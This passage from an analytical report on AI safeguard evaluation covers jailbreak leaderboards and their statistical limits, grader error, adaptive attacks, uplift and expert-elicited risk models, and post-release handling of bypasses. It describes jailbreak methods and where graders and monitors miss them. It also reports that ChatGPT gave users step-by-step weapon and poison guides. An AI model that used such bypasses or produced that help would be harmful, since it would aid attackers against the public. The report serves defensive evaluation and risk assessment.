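A real attacker's costs would differ from these prices, which cover only the fees for using the model, for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. They exclude the attacker's time and the cost of replacing banned accounts. They also do not include any check that the answers are correct, although the graders did require specific, usable detail.

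### A minimum standard

FAR.AI uses the same attacks to define a minimum standard for safeguards. A model meets it if no known or easily found attack of these kinds can reliably get usable help with the five domains. FAR.AI says developers can meet the standard with publicly described defences that several companies already use, such as separate filters on requests and answers.

A model that fails the standard has weaker safeguards than competitors already use, but FAR.AI says explicitly that a model that passes may still be insecure. According to the launch post, governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. That would rule out weak products, but a developer could not use a pass as its main evidence that residual misuse risk is low.

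FAR.AI tested only text requests sent through the API and did not run the models as agents. It also left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, because they would have been too expensive to run at this scale. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models.

### What finding nothing proves

Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted all 1,000 random variants. If a share p of all variants were universal jailbreaks, the chance of drawing none in 1,000 independent tries would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so we can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.3% of variants are universal jailbreaks. The "rule of three" gives this figure quickly by dividing three by the number of tries.

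In a space of 100 million variants, a share of 0.3% would be 300,000 universal jailbreaks. Reducing the bound to 0.01% would take about 30,000 draws without a success, and up to 10,000 jailbreaks could still exist. More random testing can show that bypasses are rare, but it cannot realistically show that there are none.

Even the 0.3% figure holds only if every variant was equally likely to be drawn, which was not quite the case. FAR.AI divided its draws about equally among 23 core techniques, some of which may allow many more combinations than others. Each variant of a technique with many combinations would then have been less likely to be drawn. If the working variants are concentrated among those techniques, their true share could be higher than 0.3%.

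A more serious problem is that attackers do not choose variants at random. Against Gemini, the red-teamer's variants succeeded about 26 times as often as random ones. The 500 expert variants that failed against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol give a looser bound of 0.6%, but they are closer to what a skilled attacker would try. Strictly, this bound covers only variants the same person would have chosen, and another expert might choose better ones.

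The same calculation applies to human testers. If ten people try to get past the safeguards and all fail, up to 26% of similar people might still succeed. With 100 testers, that figure falls to 3%. Even then, a developer who expects 200 attackers of about the same skill could not rule out six successes. Time limits also matter, because a month of failed attempts is little evidence that someone would still fail after six months.

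The 75% bar also excludes some useful bypasses. A bypass that works on 60% of the requests in a domain would not count, though an attacker could use it for most of a project and look for other ways to get the rest. FAR.AI's zeros therefore mean only that it found no bypass above its bar. A developer using such a test should also report the highest success rate any variant achieved, because a best score of 5% is much more reassuring than 70%.

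### When the grader is wrong

FAR.AI's tests produced too many answers for people to read, so a language model graded them. The model scored each answer on how fully it complied, how relevant it was and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. An answer counted as a success only if it passed on all three.

To check the automated grader, FAR.AI's staff labelled 600 answers by hand, then rechecked the 84 on which they and the grader disagreed, without knowing either verdict. After the recheck, the measured share of real successes that the grader missed fell from 28.5% to 23.6%, and the share of failures it marked as successes fell from 2.9% to 2.3%. Rechecking only the disagreements tends to make a grader look better, since it cannot reveal mistakes that the human and the grader both made.

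The grader's misses make it harder for a bypass to reach the 75% bar. If a bypass works on a share t of requests, the grader would on average record a success rate of 0.764t + 0.023(1 − t), where the first term is the successes it catches and the second is its false alarms. This rate reaches 75% only when t is about 98%. A bypass that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and usually fail the test. One that worked every time would average 76.4%, and on a test of 72 requests it would miss the bar by chance about a third of the time.

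This calculation assumes that the pooled error rates apply to every bypass, which is doubtful. All the real successes in the hand-labelled sample came from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For those two models, FAR.AI also chose the answers so that about half were ones the grader had passed and half were ones it had rejected. The sample therefore shows most directly how often each verdict was right. Of the answers the grader passed, 97% were real successes, as were 28% of those it rejected. If those proportions held for a particular bypass, a score of 75% would correspond to a true rate of about 80%. The true rate needed to reach the bar could therefore be as little as about 5 points above it or as much as 23.

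The grader missed real successes most often in biology, where it overlooked a third of them. At that rate, even a perfect bypass would score 67% on average and would usually fall below the threshold for a universal jailbreak. Grading errors may therefore partly explain why no universal jailbreaks were found in biology, though the heavy screening of biological requests is also a good explanation.

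Timm and colleagues conclude that grading errors do not affect the comparison between models. This is probably right for the large gap between the weak and strong pairs, but their sample cannot establish it. The sample contained no real successes from an Anthropic or OpenAI model, so it cannot be used to estimate how often the grader misses successes from those models. However, staff read 100 answers from each of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and found no real successes, so the grader was probably not overlooking many.

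A developer can reduce the problem by having people read the answers from every variant that scores close to the threshold. It can also lower the threshold to allow for misses. With the pooled rates, a bypass that truly works on 75% of requests would score about 58%, so the threshold would need to drop to that level.

### Attacks that adapt to the model's replies

The leaderboard tested only fixed attacks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on the same models. Franco tested Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 first and added Fable 5.1 some months later. An AI model without safeguards served as the attacker, using 7,826 harmful requests on subjects from malware to misinformation.

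An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Kind of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search that adapts to replies | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |

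The adaptive search succeeded against Fable 5 far more often than the fixed disguises did, so someone who had tested only the disguises would have concluded that almost nothing gets through. Part of the gap comes from how the study counted, because it tried six disguises on each request and counted every attempt separately. But even if all 17 successes were on different requests, the disguises would have worked on only 0.2% of the 7,826 requests, while the adaptive search succeeded on 5%.

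Franco concludes that disguising a request by itself is no longer a viable attack on frontier models. FAR.AI's results suggest that this conclusion applies only to well-defended models, since fixed attacks that combined several techniques got past the safeguards on Grok and Gemini hundreds of times.

The two studies' results for Opus 4.8 can both be correct because they tested different kinds of attack. FAR.AI looked for a universal jailbreak, a single attack that works on most requests, and found none in cyber or any other domain. Franco's adaptive search built a new attack for each request and got harmful answers to 83 cybersecurity requests, or 11.4% of those it tried. If a novice had 50 requests like Franco's, this search would get about six of them answered. Whether six answers would be enough to help depends on the threat model.

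Fable 5 did much better on the same cybersecurity requests, where four attacks succeeded (0.6%). Its overall attack success rate of 5% came mainly from other subjects, so that rate is weak evidence about the risks for which developers build their strongest safeguards.

Much of Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 came from blocking more requests. In the adaptive and persuasive tests, Fable 5 gave some answer to 56% of attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Among answered attempts, the adaptive search succeeded at almost the same rate against both models, about 10%. Franco therefore attributes most of the difference under adaptive search to how often the models respond. Blocking a request still protects against misuse, so the success rate across all attempts is the right measure of misuse risk. But Fable 5 could lose much of this protection if Anthropic made it less restrictive to help legitimate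 users.

Fable 5.1 is newer than Fable 5 but did worse in both tests. This may be partly because Franco used a different attacker model for it. Adaptive tests often have this problem, because a higher success rate can come from weaker safeguards or a better attacker. Rerunning Fable 5 with the newer attacker would help separate the two effects, but Franco has not done this.

Grading errors were a problem here too, mostly in the opposite direction from FAR.AI's. The program that guided the attacks often overreported success, and the panel confirmed between 16% and 94% of its reports, depending on the attack and model. The result also depends on how many judges have to agree. Fable 5's combined rate for the adaptive and persuasive attacks was 4.45% when one judge was enough, 2.72% when four had to agree and 0.82% when all five did. The panel saw only the answers that the program had flagged,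 so any success the program missed was not counted.

### How much each kind of test can prove

Fixed attacks are the best way to compare models, since every model faces the same test. They are also easy enough to repeat whenever a developer changes a model or its safeguards. A successful attack is strong evidence that the safeguards are weak, because it takes little skill to reproduce. But a real attacker who gets a refusal will try something else, so a failed attack is only weak evidence of safety, as Franco's results for Fable 5 show.

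A failed adaptive attack is better evidence that the safeguards are strong, but only against attackers with a similar method and budget. Franco's main search could refine its attack only three times. About half its successes against Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 came on the first step, which suggests that more steps of the same kind would add little. A better method could still succeed where this one failed.

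In February 2026 AISI introduced one such method, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. FAR.AI lists this technique among the adaptive attacks it left out, so the clean leaderboard results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol do not show that either would resist it. The technique also makes older figures for expert hours harder to interpret, because a program may now be able to do some of the work the experts did.

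Skilled people can invent attacks that no program has been given, so the best available evidence that safeguards work is that a strong, well-paid team tried for a long time to get past them and failed. This evidence is also the most expensive, and its statistical bounds are wide because there are few testers. A developer can run fixed attacks on every version to catch obvious weaknesses, then have its experts test the versions that pass, with help from adaptive programs.

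If the experts still find nothing, the developer should report how many people tried, for how long, with what access and at what pay. A reader can get a lower limit for the evasion-cost curve from "twenty contractors found no bypass in 200 hours each", but not from a statement that the model "withstood extensive red-teaming".

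## Turning test results into an estimate of risk

Red-teaming shows how much work it takes to get past the safeguards. If evading them takes longer than the model's help would save, an attacker has little reason to bother, and the red-teaming results can be enough to show that the risk is low. For less clear cases, Clymer and colleagues use an "uplift model", which combines these results with estimates of attackers' numbers, persistence and success to calculate the expected harm per year.

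### The uplift model

The model multiplies three quantities:

risk = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

The chance of success depends on how long an attacker works. Some people give up after a month and others carry on for a year, so the model averages over the time that attackers are willing to invest. In symbols:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the expected damage from a successful attempt, p(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds after time t, and f(t) describes how attackers' time is distributed. If attackers fall into a few groups, the integral is just a weighted average.

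The developer calculates this risk for a world without the assistant and again for a world with the safeguarded assistant. The difference is the risk the assistant adds. Only the success curve p(t) changes between the two calculations. Experts estimate one curve for attackers without an assistant, and use capability tests to estimate a second curve for attackers with the unsafeguarded model.

The curve for the safeguarded assistant comes from the red team's results. Suppose an attacker makes Q requests a day, so that r requests take r/Q days with the unsafeguarded model. Evading the safeguards for those requests takes a further E(r) days. The attacker then makes the same progress as before, but later:

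p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unsafeguarded(r/Q)

For example, an attacker who makes one request a day needs 30 days to make 30 requests. If evading the safeguards adds two days to each request, the same progress takes 90 days. The safeguards stretch the success curve over a longer period, so each attacker makes less progress before giving up.

The paper's printed formula for the risk without the assistant contains a mistake. It uses the unsafeguarded model's success curve, but by the paper's definitions it should use the separate curve for attackers who have no assistant. With the printed formula, the added risk would equal the safeguarded risk minus the unsafeguarded risk, so it could never be above zero.

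### The utility attack in numbers

The hypothetical attack on a regional utility shows how the model works. Suppose novices make 20 attempts a year and each success causes $100 million in damage. Half of the attackers invest one month, 30% invest three months and 20% invest twelve. The developer has set a limit of $5 million a year on the risk its assistant may add. All of these figures are invented, as is the success curve for the unsafeguarded model:

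| Time spent with the unsafeguarded model | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 10 days | 0% |
| 20 days | 0.05% |
| 1 month | 0.1% |
| 2 months | 0.5% |
| 3 months | 1% |
| 4 months | 1.5% |
| 8 months | 3.5% |
| 12 months | 5% |

Without AI, the three groups succeed 0%, 0.1% and 1% of the time. The weighted average is 0.5 × 0% + 0.3 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 1% = 0.23%. Multiplying by 20 attempts and $100 million gives an expected $4.6 million a year.

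If safeguards triple the time an attacker needs, twelve months of work gets them as far as four months would without safeguards, which gives them a 1.5% chance of success. If safeguards make the work take only 1.5 times as long, twelve months gets them as far as eight would without safeguards, and their chance is 3.5%.

| Situation | 1 month | 3 months | 12 months | Expected damage per year | Added risk |
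|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0% | 0.1% | 1% | $4.6m | – |
| Unsafeguarded model | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | $27.0m | $22.4m |
| Safeguards triple the time | 0% | 0.1% | 1.5% | $6.6m | $2.0m |
| Safeguards multiply it by 1.5 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 3.5% | $17.5m | $12.9m |

With a threefold slowdown, the assistant is well within the $5 million limit, but with a 1.5-fold slowdown it is at more than double the limit. Drawing straight lines between the points on the success curve puts the slowdown needed to meet the limit at about 2.35. A red team's finding that the safeguards slow attackers "by a factor of two or three" therefore doesn't show whether the assistant meets the limit.

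Most of the remaining risk comes from patient attackers. With a threefold slowdown, the four people a year who persist for twelve months account for $6.0 million of the $6.6 million in expected damage. If a safeguard instead delayed every attacker once, by a month, the one-month attackers would have no time left, but the twelve-month attackers would still have eleven months, and expected damage would fall only from $27 million to $21.5 million. The hours that experts need to find a universal jailbreak are a one-time delay of this kind. Bans and frequent fixes protect better against patient attackers because they cause repeated delays.

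An average slowdown can also obscure the attackers who add the most risk. If nine in ten attackers face the threefold slowdown but one in ten obtains a ready-made bypass and is not slowed at all, the added risk doubles to about $4.0 million. The developer should therefore calculate the risk for fast and slow attackers separately and average the results.

### Why the success rate needs a floor

The formula has a flaw that shows up when safeguards are very strong. Suppose safeguards make the work take twelve times as long. Someone who works for twelve months then gets as far as they would have in one month without safeguards, so their chance of success is 0.1%. The other two groups have no chance. Expected damage is $0.4 million, which is $4.2 million below the level without AI. The formula therefore implies that releasing the assistant makes the utility safer.

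This happens because the formula assumes that every attacker keeps using the assistant, however little it helps. A real attacker could work without it. The developer should therefore set each group's chance of success to at least what it would be without AI. With this floor, the calculated added risk is zero for any slowdown of about fourfold or more, including the twelvefold one. The results for the threefold and 1.5-fold slowdowns do not change.

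Even with the floor, the estimate can be too low. An attacker might use the assistant for the few answers that are easy to get and do everything else by other means, which could work better than relying entirely on the assistant or not using it.

### Testing the six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model. They say that some are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative, so any error overstates the risk.

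- Only attempts of at least two weeks can succeed.
- The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over time.
- Each attempt is independent of the others.
- The assistant affects risk only through the time an attack takes.
- Attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards.
- Attackers make a fixed number of requests a day and gain nothing from more.

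The fourth assumption, that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes, is the most likely to hide a large risk. It means that the assistant cannot attract new attackers, increase the damage from a success or persuade people to keep going. Suppose the safeguards still triple the time needed, but the prospect of AI help raises the number of attempts from 20 to 30. Expected damage rises to $9.9 million and the added risk to $5.3 million, which is over the limit. The result is the same if attempts stay at 20 but the assistant helps attackers cause $150 million in damage per success instead of $100 million.

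How long attackers persist matters even more. If early progress with the assistant encourages two of the ten one-month attackers to continue for a year, the added risk reaches $5.0 million. The model can also overestimate the risk, because repeated refusals may frustrate people into giving up early, which the model does not account for.

The model also depends on the harm requiring many requests, because each request adds to the evasion time. If an attacker needs one request a day and each takes two days of evasion, the attack takes three times as long. With the same safeguards and the same two days per request, an attacker who needs only one request every four days makes seven or eight requests for a month's work and spends about 15 days on evasion. The attack takes only 1.5 times as long, and the added risk is $12.9 million.

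Agents make this problem worse because one request to an agent can replace dozens of questions. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their safety case is hard to justify when a few requests can lead to significant harm.

They advise using an upper bound for the number of useful requests per day, to be cautious. That makes sense when testing how many answers an attacker could collect before the developer fixes a bypass. But in the formula, for a given success curve, more requests mean more evasion time and therefore less risk, so the cautious choice there is a low number.

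Attackers are also unlikely to make the same requests as before once safeguards make some requests take longer. Suppose a month's work involves 30 requests, but a weaker model without safeguards can answer 25 of them just as well. The attacker then has to evade the safeguards only five times, which adds ten days instead of 60. The work therefore takes about 1.3 times as long as it would without safeguards, rather than the three times measured in testing.

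The two-week minimum excludes people who try only briefly, and there may be many of them. If 1,000 people a year made a quick attempt, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, they would cause $10 million in expected damage, twice the limit. The minimum is reasonable for an attack that takes months, but the developer should check it again whenever agents get faster.

If the estimated chance of success for each attempt is right, the expected damage is the same whether or not attempts succeed independently. Independence mainly affects how much the damage varies from year to year. If one bypass helps every attacker at once, the damage may come in a single very bad year, which a yearly average doesn't show.

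### What if the safeguards suddenly fail?

Clymer and colleagues simulate the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak appears after release. In the simulation, attempts start at random times, and from the day the jailbreak appears, every attacker progresses as if the safeguards were gone.

In the utility example, safeguards triple the time an attacker needs, so six months of effort produces two months' worth of progress and a 0.5% chance of success. One month after the jailbreak appears, the attacker has made three months' worth of progress and has a 1% chance. The paper's pseudo-code appears to count the earlier progress twice, giving 1.5%, which errs on the side of caution.

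After a jailbreak appears, risk rises gradually because attackers still have to do the rest of the work needed to cause harm. In the paper's example, risk takes three months to exceed the limit. The developer allows itself one month to improve the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access, which leaves about two months to notice the jailbreak.

That margin depends on the inputs, and the utility example has none. The added risk there starts at $2.0 million a year. If attacks succeed or fail at the end of the time invested, it passes $5 million about three weeks after the jailbreak appears. A one-month response would be too slow even if the developer noticed the jailbreak immediately.

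Fixing the safeguards also doesn't undo the progress attackers have made. In the utility example, a lapse of exactly one month adds about $1.8 million in expected damage, roughly nine-tenths of it after the fix. The total added risk for the year would be about $3.8 million, still under $5 million. So the developer has to say whether its limit applies to the yearly total or to the rate at any moment. Clymer and colleagues' simulation compares the limit with the annualized rate.

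The simulation assumes that the jailbreak does not change how many people attempt an attack or when they start. This is doubtful if the jailbreak spreads on social media, where it could reach people who had never considered an attack. The simulation also assumes that extra requests bring no benefit, so it leaves out the possibility that attackers might use the month to collect every answer they expect to need.

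Responding within a month also fails if the red team misses a jailbreak that attackers are sharing privately, because the month starts only when the developer detects the problem. The developer then needs safeguards that hold up without repair, or tighter access limits from the start, as with attacks that take only days.

### How SaferAI builds a risk estimate

SaferAI's method begins with the attack instead of the safeguards. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps:

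1. Choose a set of scenarios that represents the wider risk, each with an attacker, a target and a type of attack.
2. Break each scenario into factors that experts can estimate.
3. Estimate those factors for a world without AI.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI system can do, such as scores on benchmarks (standard sets of tasks).
5. Ask experts how each factor would change at different levels of capability.
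6. Combine the estimates, with their uncertainty, into a figure for the whole scenario.

The method estimates expected damage per year by multiplying four main factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. Unlike the uplift model, it lets AI change all four, so it can represent an AI system that attracts more attackers or helps them choose more valuable targets.

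SaferAI's method also differs in how it calculates the chance of success. It multiplies the chances of completing each necessary step, whereas the uplift model uses a curve over time. Small errors in these estimates can compound. An attack with five steps succeeds 59% of the time if each step has a 90% chance of success, but only 33% of the time if each has an 80% chance. Splitting an attack into more steps makes each one easier to judge, but Murray and colleagues warn that it can leave out routes that an expert judging the whole attack would have considered.

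In one test of whether expert review catches bad estimates, researchers altered three of the twelve probabilities in a model before sending it to a cybersecurity specialist. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but with a single reviewer it shows only that the process can catch errors of that size.

### Expert estimates and simulation

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They measured AI capability with the benchmarks Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, and BountyBench, which tests whether a model can find, exploit or repair 40 real software vulnerabilities.

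Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts who were approached agreed to take part. They worked on a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. They considered benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty and, for each one, estimated what the risk factors would be if an AI could solve that task but nothing harder. The scenario had ten factors and five levels of difficulty, so each expert had to make 50 sets of estimates.

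Each set of estimates included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between them. The experts then discussed their reasoning in a workshop led by superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) and estimated again.

The researchers combined these estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. The computer picks one expert at random, draws a plausible value for each factor from that expert's ranges and calculates the damage. Repeating this many times gives a spread of possible results. Drawing all the values from the same expert preserves any consistent optimism or pessimism in that expert's estimates.

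A range of estimates, each with a probability, is more informative than a single figure. In the utility example, suppose the developer thinks there is an 80% chance that safeguards triple the time needed and a 20% chance that they multiply it by only 1.5. The expected added risk is 0.8 × $2.0 million + 0.2 × $12.9 million, or about $4.2 million. This is below the limit, but there is a 20% chance that the true figure is more than twice the limit.

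For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 make estimates in the roles of five invented cybersecurity specialists. One human expert checked these estimates for implausible values.

### What the cyber models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, access to the best AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage. The largest proportional increase was for phishing by amateurs. The estimates were higher still for a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. Models have improved so much that this may now be the more relevant case. The increase came mainly from additional attackers in some scenarios, and from more successful or more damaging attacks in others.

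In the other two scenarios, espionage by top state groups and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce the risk. The simulated experts argued that the tools of the time would hinder skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues also found that at least part of the apparent reduction was a statistical effect of the method. The estimates without AI had wide, lopsided ranges, and the simulated experts often replaced them with narrower, more even ones, which lowered the average.

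The human and simulated experts can be compared only on ransomware attacks against small companies. Their estimates of the chance of success at each step differed by less than 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts also estimated a much larger increase in total risk, sometimes by more than a factor of ten. Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth, but risk estimates based only on simulated experts could be far too low.

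The human estimates had problems too. One expert's figure for an AI-assisted attack was a third of the figure without AI, which the expert had apparently overlooked. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. The researchers advise against using their exact figures to make decisions.

### Combining the two methods

SaferAI's cyber models leave out safeguards and assume that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities, because determined people could still get past the safeguards of leading AI models. Murray and colleagues suggest that future versions could multiply the result by the probability that an attacker gets full access.

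The uplift model can be used to estimate such a factor from tests. In the utility example, the unsafeguarded model adds $22.4 million in risk. About 9% of that remains with a threefold slowdown, and about 58% with a 1.5-fold slowdown. The developer could apply these percentages to a SaferAI estimate for the same attack, but a scenario with more skilled or more patient attackers would need a new calculation.

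Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, build on SaferAI's approach to compare ways of releasing a model. They set the harm from a model offered through a public API at 1, then multiply it by less than 1 for restricted access and possibly by more than 1 if the developer publishes the weights. They describe their values as illustrative and say their evidence is weakest on how much each form of release changes the risk. Paired tests and red-teaming could help supply that evidence.

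The estimate of added harm depends heavily on the baseline. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of $500 billion a year for the global cost of cybercrime, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They treat the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024 as a lower bound, since many victims never report their losses. If AI raised cybercrime by 1%, the added harm would be $5 billion a year by the first figure and $166 million by the second.

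For biological weapons, they decided the evidence was too thin to support a number, and instead used the model to identify what evidence was missing.

### Which guesses matter

One can object that all these models turn guesses into figures that look like measurements. Clymer and colleagues call their own a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. A developer that wants to release an AI model could also choose inputs that are each defensible but together bring the estimated risk under the limit.

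Choosing cautious inputs only partly solves this problem, because it can make the estimate far too high. Doubling five inputs that the model multiplies together makes the estimate 32 times as high. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious estimates can "cry wolf" and burden companies needlessly.

The best reply is that people who decide without a model make the same guesses but don't state them. Writing the guesses down lets critics dispute each one and shows which would change the decision. The table shows this for the utility example with a threefold slowdown, changing one estimate at a time.

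| Estimate | Value used | Value at which added risk reaches $5m |
|---|---|---|
| How much safeguards lengthen the attack | 3 times | About 2.35 times |
| Attempts per year once the assistant is available | 20 | About 29 |
| Damage per success once the assistant is available | $100m | About $145m |
| Attackers who persist for twelve months once the assistant is available | 4 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Success after twelve months without AI | 1% | 0.25% |
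| Attempts per year, with or without the assistant | 20 | 50 |

The risk estimate is much more sensitive to how many attackers the assistant attracts than to how many there are already. If the developer underestimates the number of attempts both with and without AI, the true number has to be 2.5 times the estimate before the added risk reaches the limit. If the extra attempts happen only because of the assistant, an increase of less than 50% is enough. Experts should therefore spend more time on how the assistant would change attackers' behaviour than on how many attackers there are today.

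The slowdown estimate has the smallest margin for error, at a little over 20%, and is also the one red-teaming can improve most. If the plausible range for the slowdown is 1.5 to 3, more work on the damage estimate won't settle whether the assistant meets the limit, but a longer or better red-team test might.

This reply is weaker when many guesses contribute about equally to the uncertainty. In SaferAI's cyber models, all four factors contributed similarly, so a better estimate of any one of them would have left most of the uncertainty.

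Experiments can replace some of the guesses. Measuring uplift directly, as Vaccaro and colleagues call for, would give the success curves a better basis, though the laboratory trial with 153 novices shows that a lot of uncertainty can remain.

Modelers can also compare their predictions with what happens later. Murray and colleagues note that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, the modelers have good reason to review it. One of their ransomware models predicts an increase large enough for companies that track cybercrime to notice, although it would be hard to attribute to a particular AI system. The utility estimate is much harder to check because, with a threefold slowdown, it predicts only about one successful attack every 15 years.

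Even when attacks are common, past incidents can give a misleading estimate of the average damage if rare attacks cause most of it. Suppose 99 of every 100 successful attacks cost $20 million and one costs $8 billion. The average is about $100 million, but a developer who looked at ten past incidents would have a 90% chance of seeing only $20 million ones, and would then underestimate the average fivefold. SaferAI's experts estimated averages. Murray and colleagues say this probably understates such risks, and they recommend modelling extreme outcomes separately.

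## Grading and fixing bypasses found after release

If a developer estimates that safeguards triple the time an attack takes, that estimate holds only until someone finds a quicker way past them. After release, the developer has to learn of each new bypass, judge how serious it is, and repair the safeguards before attackers can make much use of it.

### Why a verdict reached before release decays

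Far more people look for bypasses after release than before it. Suppose each of 20 red-teamers has a 1% chance of finding a universal jailbreak in a month. There is about an 82% chance that they all fail, so the developer would probably release the model without knowing that such a jailbreak exists. If 10,000 users then try, each with a 0.1% chance of finding it in the first month, about ten will succeed on average. The chance that none of them succeeds is about 1 in 22,000.

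Once one person finds a bypass and shares it, others only have to copy it, even if the search took weeks. Pre-release measurements of the effort needed to evade the safeguards no longer apply to them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in bypass techniques so that they can get a model's help with weapons and attack plans.

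A clean test result can also go out of date within weeks. FAR.AI, which Gleave leads, tested GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and found no universal jailbreak. By August 3, Barton-Cooper and Gleave could cite one that had gotten the same model to help with cyberattacks. Both results can be right because FAR.AI tried only fixed attacks.

Giving a model new tools can increase the harm a bypass allows. Kumari points out in *Explained* that bypassing a simple chatbot yields forbidden text, while bypassing a model connected to a company's databases and software can lead to stolen data or unauthorised actions. An answer that a novice cannot use now may be enough to cause harm months later if an agent can then carry it out.

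A bypass can also become less dangerous over time because, as other models and tools improve, it adds less to what attackers could do anyway. A developer who reassesses a model therefore has to update this baseline as well as the safeguard results.

### Where warnings come from

A bounty program invites outsiders to report bypasses, usually for money. OpenAI and Anthropic run these programs for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. Researchers must apply and, if accepted, sign a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic's newer program for cyber bypasses of Claude Fable 5 is open to anyone and doesn't require a nondisclosure agreement, but it pays nothing.

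An unclaimed bounty is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants may miss a jailbreak or find one and not report it. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a universal jailbreak exists. If it does, there is a 60% chance that a participant finds it within three months, and a 50% chance that the finder reports it instead of keeping it, selling it or posting it online. The chance of a report if a jailbreak exists is therefore 30%, and three months without one lowers the probability that a jailbreak exists from 50% to about 41%. If the chances of finding and reporting it were both 90%, the probability would fall to about 16%. A developer that cites an unclaimed bounty should therefore state how many people took part, what it offered them and on what terms.

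Monitoring can detect people who use a bypass and would never report it. The developer can also search past activity for a newly discovered technique to see whether anyone used it before the developer knew about it. But a request that gets past a classifier isn't counted as blocked, so the number of blocks can fall while misuse rises. A developer that watches only this number would think misuse had fallen.

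Developers can measure how much their monitoring misses. One way is to have red-teamers misuse ordinary accounts without telling the monitoring staff, then record how many accounts the staff catch and how long it takes. Another is to compare two lists of real cases. Suppose monitoring has identified 40 accounts that used a certain bypass, and a separate police investigation finds 10, including 4 that monitoring had already caught. Monitoring then seems to catch about 40% of these accounts, which implies about 100 in total. The true number is probably higher, because careless users are more likely to appear on both lists.

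Outside researchers look for weaknesses that no attacker has used yet. The security company Gray Swan collects attacks through public competitions and runs them against new models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists the chance that a single attempt gets past each model's safeguards against chemical misuse. In November 2026 this was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that chemical and biological safeguards weaken under sustained pressure, so a persistent attacker's chance of success is higher than the rate for one attempt. Such research shows which attacks are possible, but not how many attackers use them.

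Reports of actual misuse come from victims, police, journalists and a developer's own staff. They are the only direct evidence of what attackers do, but they usually arrive after the attacker has received the model's help.

### What GPT-5 users obtained

The Wall Street Journal published an investigation on July 25, 2026 into ChatGPT's responses to requests for biological weapons and poisons. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, OpenAI had internally classed GPT-5 as high-risk in summer 2025 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. Employees kept finding problematic responses after release. Over the following year, hundreds of users asked ChatGPT how to make such weapons and poisons, and some received step-by-step guides that employees said high-school biology students could follow.

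According to Business Today, OpenAI's safeguards blocked most of these requests, and the company suspended the accounts it identified. It did not report anyone to the authorities, and the law does not require it to. Executives reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, because frequent refusals would also block health researchers. OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating in autumn 2025.

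It is hard to tell how much danger this involved. A guide that a student can follow may still be wrong or repeat information available in a library. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) calls the answers detailed and workable, a stronger description than The Decoder or Business Today gives. According to The Decoder, it is an open question whether chatbots create new risks here or only make existing information easier to find.

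The case does show that suspending an account cannot take back answers the user has already received. Most of the hundreds of people who asked probably never meant to attack anyone, but the figure gives developers a starting point for estimating in their threat model how many would try. Because OpenAI's framework ties required safeguards to the risk rating, a reviewer would want to know what evidence justified lowering the rating after staff had found bad answers.

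### Anthropic's severity scale

Once a warning arrives, the developer has to decide how urgent it is. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) points out that developers have no agreed standard for which bypasses to address first, and governments have none for when to act. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It developed the draft with partners in Project Glasswing, its program for giving trusted organisations access to its strongest models for defensive cybersecurity. A grader scores each bypass on four axes:

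- **Capability gain:** how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill an attacker who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack
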